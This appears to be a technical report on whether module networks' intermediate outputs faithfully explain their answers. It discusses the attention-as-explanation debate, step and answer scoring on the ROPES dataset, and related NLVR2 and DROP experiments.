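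Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction. One of their examples is a component trained on human-written justifications to justify another model's decisions. It will learn to write convincing text, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the other model reached its decision. In another example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would take it for the model's actual reason.

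An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights, because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided. They therefore advise against judging faithfulness by user performance. They also advise against judging it by comparing explanations with human labels, because labels record what a model should have done, and a faithful explanation must also account for mistakes.

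Subramanian and colleagues appear to do that. Their "module-wise faithfulness" is the agreement between a module's output and an annotator's, which this report calls step correctness. They use this measure because readers take a module's name as a description of what it does, so anyone who sees find[dogs] expects the module to find all the dogs. In their example, a network correctly judges the sentence "All the dogs are black" to be false for an image with two dogs, but its find module misses one of them. They conclude that find was also doing the next step, filtering for black. The program then misdescribes the computation even though the answer is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, similarly argues that explaining a model's behaviour involves identifying both what caused a decision and what behaviour people will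 attribute to the model when they see the explanation.

The two positions are compatible if we treat step correctness as a test of whether a module does what its name says. A single wrong output doesn't fail that test, because a module that searches for the cause can still pick the wrong phrase. But a find module that regularly returns only the black dogs is not doing what its name says. Even perfect step correctness doesn't show that the rest of the system relies on the module's output, because the annotator only compares that output with the passage.

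### Four premises

To get from a module's output to an explanation of the answer, we need four premises:

1. A person can read the output.
2. The output matches the step that the module is named after.
3. The system computes the answer from the output.
4. The output passes on nothing beyond what its name says it contains.

If all four premises hold for the salt question, then "Sand village has more iodized salt" describes what the Comparison module found and is part of why the system answered "Salt". When designers call a model inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating that as a claim until someone verifies it. The design of module networks makes the first premise likely, but the other three need testing.

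The fourth premise is needed because a system can use a true output in the wrong way. Suppose World Detection always put the village that answers the question first, as in "Salt village has larger developmental difficulties than Sand village". The answer network could then learn to return the first village and ignore the word "larger". The sentence would be true and the system would be using it, but the comparison would play no part in the answer, which is a case of leakage. Reliance therefore requires the answer to change as the new output implies. This network would fail that test, because it would still answer "Salt" if we replaced "larger" with "smaller". The ROPES labels at least don't teach this shortcut consistently, since the answer is the second world in the one labelled example that Ren and colleagues print.

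These premises can hold to varying degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that much of the literature consisted of such counterexamples. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Asking by region suits ROPES well. The answers might follow the modules on ordinary comparisons of two worlds but depart from them on the question about the speed of sound, where the template sentence is nonsense. If so, reporting how often the premises hold for each type of question would be more informative than calling the whole model faithful or unfaithful.

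### One question, four cases

We can see what each premise contributes by varying a single output. In the first salt question, the right answer is Salt, and the Comparison module should output that Sand village has more iodized salt. We assume all the other modules are right.

| Case | Village that Comparison gives more iodized salt | Final answer | Final answer if we reverse the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
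| Correct and used | Sand | Salt | Sand |
| Correct but ignored | Sand | Salt or Sand | No change |
| Incorrect and used | Salt | Sand | Salt |
| Incorrect and ignored | Salt | Salt or Sand | No change |

The first premise holds in all four cases because a person can always read the output. The second holds when the output is correct, and the third holds when the system uses that output. The table doesn't show whether the fourth holds, so that needs a separate check.

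An incorrect output that the system uses is the most helpful for finding an error. The developer sees that the comparison is wrong and corrects it, and the answer becomes "Salt". The wrong comparison is an implausible explanation to anyone who has read the passage, but it is faithful. The same is true when two errors cancel, and the developer can then see from the module outputs that the right answer was luck.

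The most misleading case is a correct output that the system does not use, at least when the answer is also correct. The answer may have come from general knowledge about iodine or a quirk of the question's wording, neither of which will necessarily help with the next passage. But every displayed step is true and leads to the answer, so the user has good reason to trust the system on that passage too.

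An incorrect module output that the system ignores can waste a developer's effort. If the system wrongly answers "Sand", the faulty comparison looks like the reason. The developer labels more comparisons and the module improves, but the system still answers "Sand" because the fault was elsewhere.

A user can detect some of this without any experiment, by checking whether the answer agrees with the Reasoning verdict. A mismatch means that the answer did not follow the modules. A match is much weaker evidence. Suppose the modules favour the right village 80% of the time, the answer network is right 80% of the time without using them, and their errors are independent. With two candidates, they will agree on

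$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of questions, with no reliance at all. To tell a used output from an ignored one, somebody has to change the output and see what happens to the answer.

### The dispute over attention

Six of the nine labelled outputs in the ROPES model are attention vectors, and in 2019 researchers began to argue about whether attention explains a model's predictions. The models in that dispute were mostly text classifiers. In these, a recurrent encoder, usually an LSTM, processes the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer, trained without labels for which words should get more weight, weights the vectors, and a final layer classifies their sum.

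Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to different predictions. To test for agreement, they ranked words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on film reviews, 0.20 on questions about CNN news articles and around 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball.

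For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention and kept the rest of the network fixed. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original attention fell on "waste", and the model gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The score was still 0.01 when most of the attention was moved to "was", and randomly shuffling the attention weights typically changed it by only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

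Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a weaker test, asking only whether attention identifies the most important of the vectors that reach the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted class in 8% to 12% of documents, while removing a random sentence from the same documents did not. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the class, partly because a text about sport, for example, tends to make its topic clear in several places. When they removed items one after another, following a ranking based on gradients often changed the decision sooner than following one based on attention. For every model with a contextual encoder, the gradient ranking was quicker on at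 least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was.

In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and picked new weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argue that attention can be one explanation of a prediction even if there are others ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). The film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is to be expected that many weightings give the same result.

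They proposed four tests of their own. One replaces the learned attention with equal weights. If accuracy barely falls, the model didn't need its attention, so asking what the attention explains is pointless. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they excluded those datasets. Another test retrains the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention varies with the starting point alone. On one class of medical records it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

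The third test trains a whole new model to imitate the predictions of the original while attending to different words. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original's $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards distance between their attention vectors $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such imitators on all four remaining datasets. The imitators matched the original's F1, but their attention differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

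The last test uses the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too.

| F1 by dataset | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Word-by-word network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, original model's weights | Word-by-word network, imitator's weights |
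|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset. The imitators' weights did worse than equal weights on the two sets of reviews, but as well as the originals on the anaemia records. So learned attention does pick out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accept that the imitators are a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

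How much an imitator proves depends on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg made explicit, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because one ROPES system might answer "Salt" by applying the rule in the background, and another because its encoder associates iodine with health. Their explanations ought to differ. An imitator with different attention might also reason differently, so the original's attention could still be accurate. Removing attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did, is more direct because it tests the original model.

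Serrano and Smith's way of scoring the removals has a weakness. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tested how well six measures of faithfulness distinguish real explanation methods from random scores. Measures based on whether the model's decision changed, including one modelled on theirs, did worst, while those based on the change in the model's confidence did better. For one sentence from a film review, one measure ranked an explanation best of four and another ranked it worst. Agreement with other explanation methods is also an unreliable standard, because *Order in the Court* (2021) found that those methods tend to disagree with each other.

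The task also matters. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that random attention weights hardly hurt a text classifier, whereas equal weights substantially damage a translation model. Findings from classifiers may therefore not apply where a model must relate one text to another, as in ROPES. The CNN questions are the closest case in the 2019 experiments, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the attention disturbed the predictions considerably more there. This suggests that predictions depend more on attention in reading comprehension, even though attention agreed poorly with gradients on the same task.

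More recent work still does not support attention as an explanation by itself. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to produce a certain word. At the point of decision, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that shows where information can flow but not what the model does with it. Researchers still offer attention as a partial explanation, but some now test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that received the most attention, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes.

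### What carries over to attention in modules

Unlike the attention in these classifiers, the attention in the ROPES modules is trained to mark specified spans. If the cause attention moves from "iodized salt" to another phrase, the training loss rises even if the answer stays the same. This supervision removes much of the freedom that made the imitators possible. It also gives each attention vector a meaning that a person can check, which the attention in a film-review classifier lacks.

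A module's output can also show whether an input counts for or against an answer, which attention alone does not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, showed that a heavily weighted input can count against the prediction. When they removed the most attended regions of an image, the model often became more confident in its answer. Of nine explanation methods, raw attention was the worst at indicating the direction of an effect. In the salt question, the output of Relation Classification shows that the iodized salt in Sand village is a reason against answering "Sand", which a highlight on "iodized salt" doesn't reveal.

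The labels ensure step correctness but leave open whether the answer relies on the step. A module trained on spans marked by people is much like Jacovi and Goldberg's justification writer, which learns from human justifications. Both will tend to produce what people expect. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster than unsupervised attention did. This benefit, like the highlighted punctuation marks, is not evidence of faithfulness.

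To apply the equal-weights test here, an experimenter could spread the cause attention evenly over the background and check whether the final sentence changes. The sentence might often stay the same, because it doesn't mention the cause and changes only if the verdict does. A displayed cause can therefore be correct even if the verdict doesn't depend on it.

One objection to attention as an explanation applies less to the second stage of the ROPES model. Bastings and Filippova report Grimsley and colleagues' argument that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping the rest of the network constant. The template sentence is ordinary text passed between two separate networks, so an experimenter can rewrite it without changing the question, the situation or the answer network. A reversed sentence also resembles the sentences the network was trained on.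 By contrast, deleting words from a text may change the prediction merely because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data.

### What a highlighted word stands for

Even a correct highlight can give a false impression of what a module used. A reader who sees "Sand" highlighted will assume that the module used the word "Sand", but what it received was a contextual vector. As a simplification, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $e_i$ that depends only on the word and a part $c_i$ that depends on the context. The module then receives

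$$\sum_i p_i h_i = \sum_i p_i e_i + \sum_i p_i c_i$$

The highlight shows only the weights $p_i$. If "Sand" had a weight of 1 and every other word had 0, the module would still receive the whole vector $c_{\text{Sand}}$, which might include the fact that the people of Sand village used iodized salt. Since the vector also reflects the question, it might even indicate that Sand is the wrong answer.

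The 2019 experiments contain evidence that context has this effect. When Jain and Wallace used encoders that process each word on its own, the agreement between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews and from 0.20 to 0.48 on the CNN questions. Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the attended words to change a model's decision when its encoder covered the whole text. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder covered only two neighbours on each side, and fewer still when there was no encoder. They interpret this as a sign that the recurrent encoder had spread the decisive information over many positions. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) also found that attention agrees better with the importance of the encoder's vectors than with the importance of the words themselves. None of these models was RoBERTa, but there is little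 reason to expect RoBERTa to mix information less across positions, since each of its layers lets every token draw on all the others.

In a module network, context can also lead one module to perform another's step. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of filter[red](find[car]). Even if the find module attends only to "car", the vector for that word can already encode redness from the phrase "red car". The module may then learn to find only red cars, making the filter redundant. In one of their images, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the vector for "llamas" reflected the word "eating" in the same sentence and no llama in the image was eating.

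Their remedy was to blank out the words that a module doesn't attend to and compute its input from the rest, and the module then found the llamas. This would be hard to do in the ROPES model, because its modules depend on context for both the question and the statement that iodide treats the conditions.

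## How the steps and the final answer are scored

The experiments in the ROPES paper mostly test whether each module performs its assigned step. Ren and colleagues labelled a further 5% of the training questions by hand and compared the module outputs with the labels. They scored the two-way verdicts by accuracy, and the displayed spans by F1 and a more lenient "fuzzy F1" that they introduced.

| Module output | F1 | Fuzzy F1 | Accuracy |
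|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 83.5 | 86.8 | – |
| World 2 | 84.4 | 86.1 | – |
| Effect property | 67.8 | 83.6 | – |
| Cause property, in the background | 57.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Cause value of world 1, in the situation | 69.4 | 81.3 | – |
| Cause value of world 2, in the situation | 58.2 | 71.9 | – |
| Comparison | – | – | 83.8% |
| Relation Classification | – | – | 84.5% |
| Reasoning | – | – | 74.0% |

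### How precise the step scores are

Five per cent of the training set is about 546 questions. If a module is right with probability $p$, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the measured figure will usually lie within two standard errors of the true one. For Reasoning, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.26 / 546} \approx 0.019$, which gives a margin of about 3.7 percentage points either way. The margins for Comparison and Relation Classification are about 3 points, so the gap of 0.7 between them means nothing. For the span scores, the formula gives an upper limit, because F1 can take values between 0 and 1. That limit is about 4 points for the cause property.

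These margins assume that the questions are independent, but about 21 training questions share each background passage on average. If every question about a passage had the same result, right or wrong, the sample would be equivalent to only about 270 independent questions, and the margin for Relation Classification would grow from 3.0 to 4.3 points. The margins also don't cover new writers or new passages, since the sample comes from the same seven writers as the 1,074 labelled training questions and shares many of their passages.

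The accuracies look less impressive when we allow for guessing. A module that worked out the right verdict for 68% of questions and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 84%, like Comparison. To match Reasoning, it would need to work out only 48%. Relation Classification could be easier if one kind of relation is much more common in the data. If 75% of the relations were positive, a module that always output "positive" would score 75%. Ren and colleagues don't report the balance of the labels, so we can't tell how much of the 84.5% accuracy could come from favouring the more common label.

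The cause is the weakest output. Ren and colleagues point out that long spans are harder to predict than short ones, and the average world name has 1.2 words, compared with 2.2 for causes and 2.7 for effects. But length can't be the whole explanation, because effects are longer than causes and still score 10 points higher. The model's prediction of the cause also depends on its prediction of the effect, so a mistake about the effect can lead to a mistake about the cause.

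The two cause values differ by 11 points, too much for sampling error. In their error analysis, Ren and colleagues mention situations that describe one world in detail and the other in a few words. That would explain the difference if the first world tends to get the fuller description, although they don't make this connection.

### Credit for a shared word

Fuzzy F1 counts a span as fully right if it shares at least one word with the label. One of the paper's labelled examples shows how generous this is. The background says that a cell's volume increases as it grows, and in the situation, cell X was created two weeks ago and cell Z one month ago. The question is which cell has the larger volume.

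If World Detection outputs "cell X" where the label is "cell Z", the spans share the word "cell", so the ordinary F1 is 0.5 and the fuzzy F1 is 1. If a module outputs "two weeks ago" where the label is "one month ago", the spans share only "ago", so the ordinary F1 is 0.33 and the fuzzy F1 is again 1. A model could therefore swap the two cells' ages and still get a perfect fuzzy score on both cause values, even though the error could reverse the comparison.

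Ren and colleagues justify the measure by noting that later modules use the attention weights, so the exact boundaries of a displayed span matter little. This is reasonable for a span such as "iodized" in place of "iodized salt", but less convincing for the worlds and the effect, because the system copies those spans word for word into the sentence for the answer network. Even if a missing word is acceptable, the measure shouldn't accept the wrong cell.

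Fuzzy F1 is more useful for counting clear misses. A score of 70.1 for the cause property means that, for 29.9% of questions, the displayed cause had no word in common with the label. A few of these may be acceptable paraphrases. Relation Classification was right on 84.5% of questions, so it must have been right on at least

$$84.5 + 29.9 - 100 = 14.4\%$$

of questions where the displayed cause shared no word with the label. The module may have found what it needed in the contextual vectors, or it may simply have guessed, since a coin toss would be right on about half of that 29.9%. Either way, the displayed cause does not explain the verdict in those cases.

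Ordinary F1 has a similar problem as a measure of final answers. On ROPES, unlike on SQuAD, the right and wrong answers often share a word, as "Village A" and "Village B" do. Liu and colleagues report only exact match for this reason, citing Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that F1 correlates poorly with human judgements on ROPES.

The standard SQuAD script converts text to lower case and then deletes articles, so it removes the "A" in "Village A" as if it were the article "a". If the reference is "Village B" and the prediction is "Village A", the script compares "village b" with "village". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, whereas F1 would be 0.5 if the script kept the "A".

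The effect on a whole dataset depends on how the writers named things. A system that found both candidates and chose one at random would always have an exact match of 50. Its F1 would be 50 if the candidates were "more" and "less", 75 if they were "Salt village" and "Sand village", and 83 if they were "Village A" and "Village B". Exact match is too strict when it rejects "Salt village" because the reference is "Salt", which may partly explain why human experts reached only 82.7, but it at least gives no credit for choosing the wrong village.

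### Right verdicts from wrong steps

Two mistakes cancel in the Reasoning module, so if the errors of Comparison and Relation Classification were independent, Reasoning would be right in

$$0.838 \times 0.845 + 0.162 \times 0.155 = 0.708 + 0.025 = 73.3\%$$

of cases, close to the reported 74.0%. About 3.4% of those right verdicts ($0.025 / 0.733$) would come from two wrong steps.

We can also calculate this share without assuming independence. Let $x$ be the share of questions on which both modules are right, and $y$ the share on which both are wrong. Reasoning's verdict depends only on the other two verdicts, so if the labels follow the same rule, $x + y = 0.740$. The accuracies of Comparison and Relation Classification add up to $1 + x - y$, because their sum counts the questions in $x$ twice, those in $y$ not at all and all others once. Therefore

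$$x - y = 0.838 + 0.845 - 1 = 0.683$$

and solving the two equations gives $x = 0.7115$ and $y = 0.0285$. In the sample of about 546 questions, some 16 had two wrong steps and a right verdict, which is 3.9% of the right verdicts. The modules' errors were thus almost unrelated, which is a little surprising given that both modules use the same attention vector for the cause.

Final accuracy can't reveal these cases because it depends only on the sum of the two shares, $x + y$. The minimal pairs in ROPES can't reveal them either, since both salt questions, the one with "more" and the one with "less", require the same comparison and the same relation. If the model gets both steps wrong, the errors cancel in each question and it can answer both correctly.

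A double error can occur even when the reasoning is sound. In the example about Steve, who doesn't smoke, and Bill, who does, the model took "not smoking" as the cause, which Steve has more of and which is negatively related to lung cancer. "Smoking" would work equally well as the cause, since Bill has more of it and it is positively related to lung cancer. If the label used one description and the model the other, both verdicts would count as wrong. Some of the 16 cases may be of this kind, and only a person reading the whole chain could tell.

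An answer can also be right, and so get the full answer score, when a displayed span is wrong. In the example about Tony's fishing trips, the model correctly answered that Fox Lake probably has more fish. It identified "natural mortality" as the cause, "dump waste" and "secluded valley" as the two lakes' cause values, and a negative relation, all of which make sense. But it displayed "fishing" as the effect, although the question is about the number of fish. The template sentence would be "Bear Lake has smaller fishing than Fox Lake".

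A joint score would count a question as correct only if the answer and every step are right. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $c_{ik}$ be the same for module output $k$. With nine outputs and $N$ questions, the joint score is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \prod_{k=1}^{9} c_{ik}$$

The published averages barely constrain this score. If the spans must match exactly, it can't exceed 57.6%, the average F1 for the cause, because the share of exact matches can't be higher than the average F1. It could be as low as zero, because the steps' error rates add up to more than 100%, so every question might have at least one error. Even with the fuzzy standard for spans, all the steps would be right on only about 18% of questions if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to fall on the same difficult questions,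 but calculating it would require the results for each question.

More recently, *RPTS* (2025) applied a similar idea by scoring the written reasoning of models that answer questions using both images and text. When its filter excluded correct conclusions that came from poorly scored reasoning, the accuracy of every model fell, with GPT-4o the least affected. Such a filter can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, but the result does show that every model reached some correct conclusions through poorly scored reasoning.

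### The answer scores and the choice of split

Ren and colleagues tested the final answers by five-fold cross-validation. They set aside the 1,074 questions with step labels, combined the other training questions with the official development set, and divided these roughly 11,500 questions into five parts so that no background passage appeared in more than one. In cross-validation, each part is used once as the test data while the system trains on other parts, and the reported score is the average of the test scores.

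| System, five-fold cross-validation | Development EM | Development F1 | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large (black box) | 61.4 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 71.1 |
| Five-module model | 73.0 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 77.5 |

The five-module model scored 8.4 points higher than the black-box model on exact match and 6.4 points higher on F1. The F1 difference is smaller partly because wrong answers earn partial credit under F1, on average almost 0.2 for each system, and the black-box model gave more wrong answers. On the development data, the exact-match difference was 11.6 points, so the advantage is uncertain by a few points, but there is little doubt that the five-module model scores higher.

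It is less clear whether the named steps caused the advantage. The modular system contains two copies of RoBERTa large, with about 717 million parameters in total, while the baseline contains one copy. The modules also learned from 1,074 extra questions, some of them about passages in the test folds. A fairer baseline would have had a second encoder and the answers to those extra questions. Without that baseline, we can't separate the benefit of the modules from the benefit of a larger system with more training data.

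The paper gives official test scores for the reimplemented baseline, 55.2 EM and 61.0 F1, but not for the modular system. Ren and colleagues explain that the official development set is small and that the official test set seems to differ from the rest of the data. They point out that the test backgrounds contain 3,988 different words, compared with 2,008 in the development set. This is weak evidence of a difference by itself, because the test set also has more backgrounds, 171 compared with 51.

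Liu and colleagues had better evidence of a difference. They ran a syntactic parser over the passages and sorted the answers by grammatical type.

| Type of answer | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase, such as "cup B" | 84.2% | 85.2% | 47.2% |
| Verb phrase, such as "increase" | 3.4% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| Adjective phrase, such as "lower" | 9.2% | 10.3% | 19.4% |
| Adverb phrase, such as "more easily" | 2.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
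| Other | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% |

Most noun-phrase answers come from the situation, while the other types usually come from the question. A system trained on ROPES therefore learns to look for answers mainly in the situation, but in the official test many more of them come from the question. Some of the new types are also harder. Liu and colleagues' black-box baseline got 60% of noun-phrase answers right but only 38% of verb phrases, which can be as long as "acquire it from other organisms".

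The baseline also made different kinds of errors on the two sets. On the development set, its three highest-scoring candidates included the right answer for 97.4% of questions, so nearly all its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate. On the official test set, the top three included the right answer for 80.2% of questions, and the top ten for 88.5%. A module that compares two worlds can help choose between candidates, but it is less obviously useful when the right answer is not among them. Liu and colleagues recommend treating the development set as a test on familiar data and the official test set as a test on unfamiliar data.

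The shift was a legitimate reason to use a different split, but cross-validation brought back the problem of familiar writers, which Lin and colleagues had solved with the official split. Ren and colleagues separated the folds by background passage, not by writer, so most writers probably appear in both the training and test data. The same kind of baseline reached 64.0 EM in their folds and 55.2 on the official test, so the folds are clearly easier.

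The folds also suit the modules, because about 85% of their answers are noun phrases, often the name of a world, and the template sentence is built around two such names. For an answer such as "less" or "increase", the answer network has to do more processing after reading the sentence. The 72.4 EM is therefore evidence that the system handles new passages with familiar writers and mostly familiar answer types. It isn't comparable with official test scores, and the advantage over the baseline might have been smaller on the official test.

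### General language models on ROPES

Ren and colleagues argued that ignoring the reasoning process "hinders" black-box models "from achieving their best performance". The black-box model in their comparison was RoBERTa large, an encoder with about 355 million parameters. General language models have since changed the comparison, although their ROPES scores are harder to find and interpret. Ai2, which created the dataset, announced that it would archive its public leaderboard in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions. The scores below come from three 2026 papers about storing a text in a model's weights. Each includes, for reference, an ordinary model that reads the text in its input.

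Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, tested Qwen3-4B (four billion parameters). Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, tested Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*, tested both on an altered version of ROPES and used another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

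| Model and input | Source | F1 | Recall | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with the text, free-form answers | Zhong and colleagues | 2.4 | 98.9 | – |
| Qwen3-4B with the text, told to output only the answer | Zhong and colleagues | 57.1 | 90.1 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B with the text | Charakorn and colleagues | 74.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B with the altered text | Shi and colleagues | – | 97.8 | 95.9% |
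| Gemma-2-2B with the altered text | Shi and colleagues | – | 84.7 | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without the text | Shi and colleagues | – | 82.9 | 65.0% |

The first two rows come from the same model on the same questions. Without an instruction about format, its precision was 1.2%, or about one reference word in every 80 words of output. An instruction to output only the answer raised its F1 from 2.4 to 57.1. This gain reflects shorter answers much more than better reading. Charakorn and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen3-4B, which remained wordy even when instructed to be brief, so they reported its recall instead.

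Recall overstates accuracy, however, because a long answer that discusses both villages includes the right name even if it concludes with the wrong one. Without the text, Qwen3-4B had a recall of 82.9, but the judge accepted only 65.0% of its answers. F1 can even rank two models in the opposite order from the judge. In the table, Gemma-2-2B has a higher F1 than Qwen3-4B, but the judge accepted far fewer of Gemma-2-2B's answers. The most likely explanation is that Gemma-2-2B's answers were shorter, although the papers also used somewhat different prompts and versions of the data.

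The best guide to current performance is therefore the 95.9% that Shi and colleagues report. Their version has 1,688 questions on 203 situations, as does the official development set. After the original text, they added a correction notice that changed some of the facts. In the example about Seattle and St. Louis, the notice moves the coal-fired power plant from St. Louis to Seattle, so Seattle now has the dirtier air. The model had to follow the correction and still apply the rule from the background. Memory of the published answers is thus less likely to explain the score, at least for questions whose answer changed.

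The 95.9% comes from a language-model judge rather than exact matching, so we can't subtract 72.4 from it or compare it directly with the human experts' 82.7. GPT-assisted benchmark construction relied on the same judge model for quality checks, and the judge saw only the question, the reference and the answer. Still, a small model with no named modules answered nearly all the questions acceptably. It scored 65.0% without the text, so general knowledge and guessing can answer many ROPES questions, but reading the text added 31 points.

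Named modules are thus not necessary for high accuracy on this task. They may still have helped the smaller encoder used in 2020, since Qwen3-4B has more than five times as many parameters as the whole two-stage system and was pretrained differently. These scores also don't imply that intermediate steps are useless, because a model that writes 80 words before it stops may well be working through the cause and the comparison in that text. A direct test of whether the modules improve accuracy would train two copies of the same modern model on the same questions and add named modules to only one.

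## What modules learn from final answers, and what extra training signals change

Ren and colleagues trained their modules on step labels, so their step scores are a poor guide to what modules learn from final answers alone. Most earlier module networks learned only from final answers, and researchers had judged their intermediate outputs mainly by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues measured these outputs systematically, using one network for images and one for text.

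### Scoring the steps on images and text

The image network works on NLVR2, a dataset in which each item pairs two photographs with a sentence that is true or false of them. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each image, and LXMERT, an encoder pretrained jointly on images and text, computes vectors for the boxes and the words. A module such as find then outputs a probability for each box. The team supplied the program for every sentence, so parser errors could not cause wrong outputs.

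For 536 sentences, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if its overlap with an expert's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The step score is F1, averaged over the sentences. The highest possible score is 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

For the text network, the team marked the spans that each module should output on 215 DROP questions. If the correct output consists of $N$ spans, and $P_i$ is the total attention that falls inside span $i$, the score is

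$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_i$$

and lower is better. Suppose a paragraph mentions three field goals, and find[field goals] gives each of them 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 elsewhere. The score is $-3 \ln 0.3 \approx 3.6$. If find instead puts 0.98 on the longest field goal and 0.01 on each of the others, the score is $0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61 \approx 9.2$.

The best possible score is zero for a single span and $3 \ln 3 \approx 3.3$ for three spans, when each gets a third of the attention. The score grows without bound as the attention on a correct span approaches zero. The measure can therefore rank two networks on the same questions, but a figure such as 6.5 has no meaning by itself.

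### A counting module that can replace the earlier steps

Every NLVR2 program has a count module near its end, so feedback from the true-or-false answer must pass through it to reach the find and filter modules. Subramanian and colleagues tried three versions of the count module.

The most flexible version adds up the visual features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and a small network turns the result into a number. The simplest version just adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the output of find or filter. But it counts a dog twice if two overlapping boxes contain it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The third version doesn't use the visual features either, but it has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones.

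| Network on NLVR2 | Answer accuracy | Step F1, all modules | Step F1, find | Step F1, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Merging counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Merging counter, context removed from word vectors | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Merging counter, find and filter pretrained with labels | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
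| Merging counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The flexible counter almost matches the black-box model on accuracy but has by far the worst intermediate outputs. For the sentence "there are three people", its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the final count was still three. A counter with access to the visual features can learn to recognise the people itself. Once it does, a wrong output from find no longer causes a wrong answer, so training does little to correct it.

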